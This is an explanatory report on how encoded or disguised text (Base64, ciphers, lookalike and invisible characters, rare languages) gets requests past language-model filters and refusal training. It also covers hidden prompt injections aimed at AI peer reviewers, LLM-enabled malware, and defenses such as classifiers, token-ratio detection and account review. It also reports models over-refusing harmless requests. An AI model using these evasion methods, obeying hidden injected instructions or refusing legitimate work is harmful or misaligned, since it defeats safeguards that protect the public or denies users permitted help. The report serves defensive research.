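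In 2025 Anthropic solved the problem much as the antivirus makers had, by documenting a string that always triggered a refusal, wherever it appeared in the text the model read. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an outsider who got the string into that text could stop an application from working, and that the refusals would continue until someone cleared the conversation. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and its documentation no longer includes one.

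The EICAR string has caused similar trouble, and Grooten notes that not all uses of it have been harmless. But the 2003 definition limits the damage, because a scanner that follows it won't react to the string in the middle of a log file. Anthropic's string had no such restriction. A similar rule, such as requiring the string to be the entire prompt, would have kept most of the benefit for developers while making the string much harder to plant. Developers can also test without a live trigger by giving their application a recorded refusal and watching how it responds.

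Malware authors have included text meant to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine a file. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that YARA rules and behavioural checks still work. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* stresses that the refusal comes from the filter around the model, and that the model itself may be able to recognise the malware. A security team should therefore treat a refused file as unchecked.

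### Code that no scanner has seen before

An attacker who asks a model for a new program may get code that no scanner maker has seen, so no signature will match it. The security company Huntress found an example after a break-in on 3 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates the company's report to 8 July.

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes how an attacker used stolen login details to open a remote session on a company's Windows server. Within minutes the attacker ran a script that collected information from Active Directory, the system many organisations use to manage their users and computers. The script saved lists of users, computers and groups, and summarised them in a neatly formatted web page. About half an hour later the attacker brought in a legitimate tool for copying large amounts of data, then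 a well-known program for finding shared folders.

Huntress calls the script undeniably AI-generated. The script's title described it as fully fixed and 100% working, which suggests that somebody pasted error messages into a chatbot and asked for corrections. The script tried five ways of finding the network's main directory server where one or two would have been enough. It also contained a placeholder server name that the attacker should have replaced. None of these signs is conclusive alone, since people also leave placeholders in code they copy from tutorials. Together they are convincing evidence that the script was AI-generated, though they don't identify the model.

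A hash of this script would be useless against the next attacker, whose model would write a different one. Huntress concludes that defenders should concentrate on behaviour, because a model can easily change the wording of a program but not the steps an attack requires. Any version of this script has to request the list of users from the directory, and Windows can record that request. Huntress reconstructed the whole script from Windows' log of the commands it had run.

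Huntress sells this kind of monitoring, and its report gives no figures for how often the method catches such scripts or raises false alarms. Its argument is sound, but it makes the change look more sudden than it was. When AMTSO adopted its paper in 2012, virus laboratories were already receiving tens or hundreds of thousands of unique malicious files a day. The industry had responded by examining behaviour and running suspicious files in isolation, and AMTSO described the EICAR file as a survivor from an earlier period. Models now let attackers with little programming skill get custom code too. So far this seems uncommon in real attacks, since only 12 of the 405 AI-linked samples in Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) had turned up on the customer computers Unit 42 monitors.

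Behavioural detection also has drawbacks. Auditors and administrators list all the users on a network too, so alerting on every such request would mostly flag legitimate work. The sequence of events is much better evidence. An unusual remote login, followed a few minutes later by a full directory listing and then by a bulk-copying tool, would be suspicious in most companies, although each event can be innocent. But a monitoring system can't detect the sequence until part of the attack has happened. A signature can stop a known program before it runs, whereas in this case the defenders would have had about half an hour between the script running and the copying tool arriving.

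Signatures could still have helped here, because the program for finding shared folders was already well known. Attackers who use a model for one step often rely on standard tools for others. If a scanner detects one of those tools, defenders may discover the rest of the attack.

### Searching for prompts and keys

Some malware requests the malicious code it needs from a language model while running, so that code isn't in the file a scanner examines. But the file has to contain a prompt for the model, and usually an access key, a long password that a company such as OpenAI uses to identify the account to charge.

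In the 2025 talk *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how their team at the security company SentinelOne turned both into signatures. A provider's keys have a recognisable structure, and OpenAI's contain the same encoded identifier. The team wrote YARA rules for these structures, applied them to a year of files from the scanning service VirusTotal, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

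According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these files came from harmless programs whose developers had left their keys inside by mistake. A key is therefore a reason to inspect a file more closely, but automatically blocking every file with a key would mainly block harmless programs.

The team also searched programs for embedded prompts and had a small language model judge whether each prompt had a malicious purpose. This method is more selective, because a prompt often states what the program is for. For example, a photo editor would have little reason to contain an instruction to write code that encrypts a user's files. The search uncovered MalTerminal, a program that asks GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro think it may be the earliest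 known malware of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, so it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers.

An embedded key is also a weakness for the attacker. If the provider cancels it, every copy of the malware that depends on it loses access to the model at once, including copies that no scanner has found. Defenders rarely have such a simple way to disable installed malware. But cancelling a key works only when the malware uses a commercial service. A program that relies on an open-weight model needs no key from a provider, so a search for keys won't find it. A scanner may still find the prompt if it is stored in a form the scanner can read.

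## Why encoded text gets past filters

A program that searches for a phrase will miss the same phrase written in another form. This is a particular problem for language models, because they can often read the other form without help.

An encoding rewrites text by a fixed, public rule that anyone can reverse. Base64, a common encoding that email systems use for attachments, turns each group of three bytes into four characters from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols. The word "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=", where the equals sign fills the incomplete last group.

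Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks any text containing a word on its list, and the list includes "hello". The Base64 version, "aGVsbG8=", doesn't contain those five letters in that order, so it gets through. A model trained on plenty of Base64 may still recognise the greeting and reply to it. Adding "aGVsbG8=" to the list would help only a little. Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the same word comes out differently depending on where it falls in a sentence.

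Encryption also follows a rule, but reversing it requires a secret key. Without the key, neither the model nor the filter can read a properly encrypted message. Translation requires knowledge of both languages, not just a rule. A paraphrase changes the words but stays in the same language, so a filter can read all of it but may still miss its purpose.

An encoding attack is an attempt to get text past a safeguard by writing it in a form that the model can read but the safeguard cannot. The term includes translation into a language the safeguard doesn't support, although that isn't encoding in the strict sense. It doesn't include paraphrase.

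### Two conditions

An encoding attack works only if the model can interpret the disguised text and no safeguard catches it. If *r* is the share of disguised requests that the model interprets correctly, and *m* is the share of those that every safeguard misses, then the share that succeeds is *r* × *m*. A safeguard can catch encoded text without decoding it, for instance by blocking anything that looks like Base64, but this would also block a programmer who pastes in an ordinary configuration file.

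A filter on requests is separate from the model and often much simpler. A word list can't decode anything, and a small classifier may never have learned an encoding that the large model decodes easily.

Encoding a request doesn't affect a filter that checks the model's answers if the answer is in plain English. Encoding gets past this filter only if the answer is also in a form the filter can't decode, which requires the model to write the encoding correctly as well as read it.

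It is less obvious why encoded text gets past refusal training, because that safeguard is part of the model that reads the text. If the model understands a disguised request for ransomware, we would expect it to refuse as usual.

### Abilities that reach further than safety training

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, and it picks up Base64 along the way. Safety training comes later and uses a smaller, less varied set of examples, which probably includes few requests in Base64 or none. The model's ability to follow instructions carries over to the encoded text, but its habit of refusing may not. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. (They also describe a separate weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training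 to be helpful against its training to be safe. That one needs no disguise.)

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested 32 harmful requests on the leading models of early 2023, with the answers labelled by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the plain requests and 34% of the Base64 ones, and it refused the rest of the Base64 requests. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests. Its responses to 91% of them were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the text.

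For GPT-4, *r* was about 1 and *m* was about a third. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have understood about three of the 32 requests, answering one and refusing two, so its *m* was also about a third. Three requests are far too few for a reliable estimate, but reading ability could explain the whole difference between the two models. GPT-4's 34% also depended on more than Base64 alone, since it answered only 6% to 16% of requests in three other versions of the Base64 test.

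The explanation is plausible, but Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly, since outsiders can't inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Later writers have widely adopted it. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies it to models that read images as well as text. Safety training has to cover each new kind of input that a model learns to read.

### Six classes of disguise

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, including encoding and obfuscation, persuasion, and role play. Published methods of disguising text fall into roughly six classes.

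Standard encodings, such as Base64 and Morse code, have public rules and appear often in ordinary text, so large models tend to learn them. A conventional program can also reverse them reliably. Simple ciphers replace each letter according to a rule, as ROT13 does by moving every letter 13 places through the alphabet. These ciphers are often harder for a model because it processes text as tokens instead of single letters and its training data contains fewer examples of them.

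Altered characters include digits in place of letters and lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", which has a different code from the Latin "a". A person may not notice the substitution, but a program that compares codes finds no match. Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but are still part of the text. According to *Out of Sight* (2026), the software that divides text into tokens processes these characters along with the visible ones, so they can reach the model.

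A model may have learned enough of a rarely used language to follow a request in it, while its safety examples and the filter's word list are mostly in English. Text can also be drawn as large letters made from rows of punctuation marks, and a filter that reads the rows as ordinary text finds only punctuation. Derczynski and colleagues list a probe for invisible text in addition to garak's encoding probes.

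### Hidden text in documents

Text hidden in a document, like the line in the job candidate's CV, can carry a prompt injection. Attackers hide such text mainly to deceive the person who gives the document to a model.

The hidden text is often unencoded. White letters on a white page, for example, are hidden only from people looking at the page. A program that extracts the text from the file gets ordinary English, so the model has nothing to decode, and a filter that receives the extracted text can check every word.

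*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) documents 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers in July 2025. Journals ask researchers to judge a paper before publishing it, and some of these reviewers give the paper to a language model. The instructions ranged from a demand for a positive review to a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), they were often in white or microscopic text. Searches at the time found none in published, peer-reviewed papers, but authors could have removed the instructions after review.

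It is less clear how well such instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden instruction, taken from a real preprint, to write a positive review with no negatives. The model mentioned negatives anyway. It rated the paper very highly with or without the instruction, so the test could have detected little, if any, increase in the rating. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers reported.

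Invisible characters can also encode an instruction. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models on ordinary-looking text containing such instructions and collected 8,308 outputs. Some models followed the invisible instructions, and they did so much more often when they had tools. The largest difference was equivalent to a rise from 5% to about 62%. One likely reason is that a model that can run code can use it to decode the instructions.

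### Results since 2023

Some early reports of successful disguises were exaggerated. One study had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many researchers had counted any answer without a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues had people grade 1,361 answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that a search for refusal phrases overstated the grade by 0.48 on average. They proposed a stricter score:

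score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful therefore scores close to 0.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, April 2026) used this kind of score for 150 harmful requests in Base64. The averages were only 0.139 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.112 for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64, and none of the three models could decode ROT13. Orgad and colleagues attribute the averages to a small number of harmful answers, but 21% of the 14B model's answers and 18% of the 32B model's scored above 0.3.

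*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives lower figures. Base64 succeeded in 0% to 1.5% of cases on five open models, and ROT13 never succeeded. Qwen2.5-14B is in both studies. Its success rate was 1.5% in one, while 21% of its answers scored above 0.3 in the other. The studies used different requests and different measures of success, which probably explains much of the gap.

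A low success rate can mean that a model refused or that it didn't understand. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, distinguished between the two by testing five small open models on 300 harmful requests, in plain English and in six disguised versions. The table compares the combined Base64 results with those of Wei and colleagues, who used similar but not identical categories.

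| Models given Base64 requests | Answered | Refused or handled safely | Not understood or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, 2023 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Five small open models, 2026 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 66.9% |

The small models of 2026 resemble GPT-3.5 Turbo more than GPT-4. When asked in plain English, they gave 343 harmful answers, most of them from Mistral 7B. When the same requests were encoded in Base64, none got a harmful answer, but in 299 cases this was because the model misunderstood the request. Mistral 7B, for example, answered a request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. A test that recorded only compliance would have counted these misunderstandings as an improvement in safety. Their share may be somewhat too high, because the automatic judge labeled answers as misunderstandings more often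 than a human checker did.

Refusals can be misleading too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on harmful and harmless requests written with lookalike letters. The harm gap is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones on similar subjects. In plain English, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With lookalike letters, it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero. The model was reacting to how the requests looked, not what they asked for. This stops the attack, but it would also turn away a user who had innocently copied text with odd characters from a website. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. On a test with only harmful requests, it would have scored slightly worse than Llama,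 although it was much better at telling the two kinds apart.

One recent result points the other way. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open models and counted 62.3% of the answers to disguised requests as at least partly harmful, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. But only 7.1% of the answers to disguised requests counted as fully harmful. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, and nobody had yet validated its labels properly. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm, and Niloy and Rahaman call the 62.3% provisional. Their requests also mixed several kinds of disguise, some probably easier for a small model to read than Base64. The 7.1% figure is safer to use because it is more consistent with the other recent studies.

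Evidence on leading models is scarcer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that fixed disguises, including some that weren't encodings, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These rates are far below those for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in 2023, although the requests and scoring were different. Tests with fixed disguises are also weak evidence about attackers who change approach after each refusal.

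### What disguise does to the answer

An attacker who gets an answer may still get a bad one. A model that has to decode a question while working on it can misread a word or lose track of a step. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to grade the quality of harmful instructions, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

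tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered, so refusals didn't affect the result. On the hardest mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 44.5% right. Translating the questions into other languages reduced its accuracy by more than 40%, to below 27%. Some jailbreaks that didn't disguise the question barely reduced accuracy. The loss in accuracy was about as large for a model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion, so the researchers concluded that greater capability didn't reduce it.

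Newer models can keep most of their accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on five sets of biology questions with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the study tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question were much more likely to answer it correctly.

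They conclude that developers shouldn't count on disguise to make a leading model's answers much worse. That is sound advice for questions with short answers, but longer work may suffer more because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent's task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%. Writing malware is more like an agent's task than a multiple-choice question, but none of these experiments measured it.

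### Are more capable models more exposed?

Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could be more vulnerable, because their abilities might grow faster than the coverage of their safety training. They noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13 and suggested that GPT-5 might.

More capable models are better at reading encoded text. GPT-4 understood Base64 that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and the stronger Claude models decoded more ciphers than the weaker ones. A model that can't read a disguised request is protected by accident, and it loses that protection as it improves. Low attack success rates on small models therefore don't predict how well the same attacks would work on a larger one.

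However, success also depends on the safeguards. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 1 and *m* stays the same, ten times as many attacks succeed. To prevent any increase, *m* must fall to a tenth of its earlier value or less. The results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggest that *m* has fallen by much more than that, since these models can almost certainly read most common encodings and still rarely gave harmful answers. A capable model can also recognise a harmful purpose once it has decoded the text, and refuse if its training has taught it to.

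Comparisons within groups of small models don't show that larger models are more exposed either. Qwen2.5-32B had a slightly lower harm score than Qwen2.5-14B. Niloy and Rahaman found that larger models tended to be less vulnerable to their attacks overall, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Size is also only a rough measure of capability, and developers train their models for safety in different ways.

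The claim is therefore true only if the safeguards stay the same, as they might if a company replaced the small model in its chatbot with a much better one but kept filtering requests with the old word list. The new model would understand encoded requests that the old one answered with nonsense, and the word list would miss as many of them as before. Whether more of them succeeded would depend on the new model's refusals and on any filter that checked its answers.

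## How encoded text is caught

A company in that position can keep its word list if it changes encoded text back before the filter checks it.

Normalisation converts characters to a standard form. A short program can delete invisible characters and use a published table of lookalikes to treat the Cyrillic "а" as a Latin "a". This takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't decode Base64 or translate a request written in another language. It can also damage harmless text, because replacing lookalikes turns a Russian sentence into gibberish and deleting invisible characters breaks Persian spelling and many emoji. Developers can avoid the damage by normalising a copy for the filter and giving the model the original.

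A conventional program can also reverse Base64 and pass the result to the filter, but it must first identify which parts of a message are encoded. The word "test", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. The program also handles only the encodings its developer listed. A language model can decode many more, but each request then needs at least one extra model run, and the model may restate the request incorrectly.

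### Recovering a request and checking it again

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested decoding by two small language models that read images as well as text. The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five as text and six as images. The model under attack first transcribed any image and restated the request in plain language, then one of five off-the-shelf filters checked the restatement. In a stricter set-up, the filter also checked the undecoded text and blocked the request if either version looked harmful.

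An attacker can try every disguise, so Zhang and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of the eleven worked. With the best filter alone, 66% of requests succeeded against one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Averaging over the disguises separately would have given a figure of about a fifth or less. The full results for that model were:

| Filter | Harmful requests that succeeded: filter alone / decoded / checked again | Harmless requests refused: filter alone / decoded / checked again |
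|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 68% / 43% | 48.2% / 62.3% / 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 68% / 50% | 49.3% / 62.0% / 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 71% / 63% | 65.2% / 59.2% / 84.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66% / 78% / 49% | 29.0% / 33.2% / 35.5% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 81% / 58% | 44.3% / 47.2% / 61.8% |

Decoding alone helped less than one might expect, and it made LlamaGuard-3 worse. For one type of disguise, that filter blocked 94% of requests in the form the attacker sent, but only 21% of the plain restatements, which had lost the features it recognised. Checking the original text as well fixed this and lowered the attack success rate for every filter on both models, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 configurations kept the attack success rate at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

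Four of the five filters can't read images, so they blocked none of the requests in image form until they had a transcription. How many more harmless images they then blocked depended heavily on the filter. With transcriptions, LlamaGuard-3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and only 9 points more of the harmless images. WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the attacks, but also 69 points more of the harmless images.

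These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 25.8% of them even without a filter. The study is still good evidence that decoding requests is a poor defence by itself. Decoding also required roughly two to four times as much computing. Zhang and colleagues didn't test filters that check the model's answer, which might have stopped some of the remaining attacks.

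### Noticing that text is encoded

A program can notice that text is encoded without working out what it says. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this by counting tokens. Common words usually have a token of their own, whereas encoded text looks unfamiliar and has to be built from short fragments. One of their examples is an English passage of 613 characters, which GPT-4o's software divides into 128 tokens. After a simple cipher has shifted every letter three places through the alphabet, the same passage takes 294:

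613 / 128 ≈ 4.8 characters per token in English

613 / 294 ≈ 2.1 characters per token in the cipher

The best threshold for GPT-4o was 2.92, so a program would flag the second version and pass the first. Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. It classified more than 99% correctly with the tokens of each of four model families. The method takes almost no extra computation, because the software has to divide the text into tokens anyway. It works on passages as short as about three tokens, so a program can also find an encoded part of a long message by checking a small window at a time.

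Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the method needs an extra step to tell them apart from encoded text. More fundamentally, the 99% measures how well the method separates encoded text from ordinary English, not how well it separates attacks from honest requests. Many honest requests contain encoded text.

Programmers handle encoded text all day. Base64 can appear in web pages, where it encodes small images, and in configuration files, security certificates and the tokens that keep a user signed in. Web addresses have their own encoding for spaces and accented letters. Security staff see even more encoded text, because attackers often encode the commands they run on a victim's computer. An analyst who finds such a command in a log may paste it into a chatbot and ask what it does. Blocking everything that looks encoded would stop that analyst, who probably already gets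 more false refusals than most people. It makes more sense to decode the text or send it to a more careful filter.

### Training the model on more forms

If encoded requests succeed because safety training covers fewer forms of text than the model can read, developers can extend that training to more forms without adding to the cost of each request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests cover jailbreaks in general, not only encodings.

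The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the fixed test prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past those earlier models, so they were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes Astra's own score more convincing. This kind of training can also increase false refusals. Astra handled 97.8% of harmless biology requests without needless refusal, slightly less than Sol's 98.9%.

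It's unclear how far such training carries over to new forms. When Anthropic researchers trained a model on successful attacks, the improvement didn't reliably carry over from, for example, ordinary text to code. This was one reason they built separate classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. They began with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The constitution for chemical weapons allowed explanations of school chemistry and blocked advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests of both kinds and answers to them.

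Sharma and colleagues then made many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or putting it into the form of a known jailbreak, without changing its meaning. This trained the classifiers on many forms of the same request, which ordinary safety training seems to lack. Adding more kinds of transformation generally improved the results. They also trained the request classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token, so the service can stop it partway through.

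Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the results here are for the first, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, none of them reported a jailbreak that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for Anthropic to realistically offer it to customers.

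The second version had smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics. Researchers ran an automated test on it using jailbreaks about chemical weapons, with methods absent from its training data. They built the attacks from published jailbreaks, ciphers, translations and rewordings, and discarded any that failed even on a model without safety training. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and with them fewer than 5% did. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. These increases are small enough for practical use, but no human attackers had targeted this version.

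*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses answers that look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. It replaces its predecessor's two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The exchange classifier costs 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so a cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to it.

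In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already calculates as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. It could be especially useful against encoded text, because those numbers reflect how the model has interpreted the message. This is a conjecture, since the tests mixed many kinds of attack.

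The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
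| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The earlier pair added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the final system adds less than 1%. The 0.050% figure comes from running the system in the background for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% in their own table is a fairer comparison and makes the improvement much smaller.

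The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier pair's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate. This is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps, although the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

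All of these tests concerned weapons, not malware. The method should transfer, because a developer can write a constitution for any subject, but malicious code may be harder to distinguish from legitimate work than weapons chemistry is. OpenAI already uses a similar system for cybersecurity, in which a fast classifier flags messages on the subject and a slower model decides whether to block the answer. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors GPT-6 Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer while the slower model checks it.

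### False alarms

A small error rate still produces many errors when nearly all requests are honest. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and that its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of everything else. These rates are close to those of the 2025 classifiers. The filter raises

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.004 × 999,900 ≈ 4,000 false alarms

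so only about 2.3% of its alarms are attacks. If the service blocks every flagged request, it turns away 42 honest users for each attacker. If people review the alarms at five minutes each, they need about 340 hours.

Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms, and 16% of alarms would be attacks. A second check can reduce false alarms further. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 attacks and 40 honest requests remain flagged. The service misses five more attacks but avoids nearly 4,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues could let their first stage flag so much traffic because a flag there only led to another check.

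Anthropic set its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block more borderline requests than earlier models' classifiers did, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It may pass blocked queries to a less capable model, so an honest user often gets a weaker answer instead of none. That answer may well be enough for an analyst with an encoded command.

The calculation also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, the same filter would raise 9,500 true alarms and about 3,960 false ones. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be true when the filter checks people already under suspicion.

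### Reviewing an account

An attacker who is looking for an encoding that works will usually fail several times first, and account monitoring can connect those failures.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes an automatic process. If an organisation's requests repeatedly exceed a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. A developer can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole application. OpenAI can also hold back a suspicious user's answers until extra checks finish.

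The guide applies these blocks mainly to biology and chemistry, but the system card for Astra extends account reviews to cybersecurity, where they cover activity such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. OpenAI gives accounts it considers risky a stricter version of the model and monitors more of their history. Trained staff also assess flagged accounts using context such as the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time.

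Reviewing accounts reduces users' privacy somewhat, and it is slow enough that an attacker may have a useful answer before anyone notices the pattern. Mistakes can also be serious. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, and it calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool that may catch valuable defensive work. For example, a security tester who tries forty encodings against a client's chatbot looks much like an attacker.

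### If every filter can be beaten

The obvious objection to filtering is that somebody will eventually get past any filter, because an attacker needs only one form of a request that the developers didn't anticipate. An attacker can also publish a successful method, so that others can use it without having to find one themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind. Experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

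They reply that safeguards can still make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from their human test. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards. This figure was low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. Refusal training reduced the success rate to 14%, a classifier on requests to 2%, and a further classifier on answers to 0.5%.

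Layers of defence trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks, so combining them helps less than it would if their failures were unrelated. Three layers with unrelated failures that each missed one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. In the July study, checking the same request twice with the same filter left at least 43% of attacks successful on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Zhang and colleagues added a different kind of defence, which rewords a request several times and takes a vote, the figure fell to 30% with about the same number of false refusals. They tried this with only one model and one filter, but the result suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different layer than from repeating the same one.

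Repeated attempts also increase the risk of being noticed. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a review, the chance of at least one review after 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This assumes the company can connect the attempts. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is sensible but hard to enforce.

Attackers have to do more work, but not always much more. Testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in Anthropic's final system, and a criminal group can spend that long. The answers they get may be poor, however. Two attacks of a kind that had defeated the earlier classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

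Poor or missing answers do the most damage to a long project whose parts all have to be right. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting ten in a row. This reasoning is persuasive for a chemical weapon, because a beginner can't easily tell a wrong instruction from a right one. It is weaker for malware, whose author can test each answer and ask for corrections. Layers of defense therefore probably protect less against malware than the weapons tests suggest, and monitoring repeated requests matters more.

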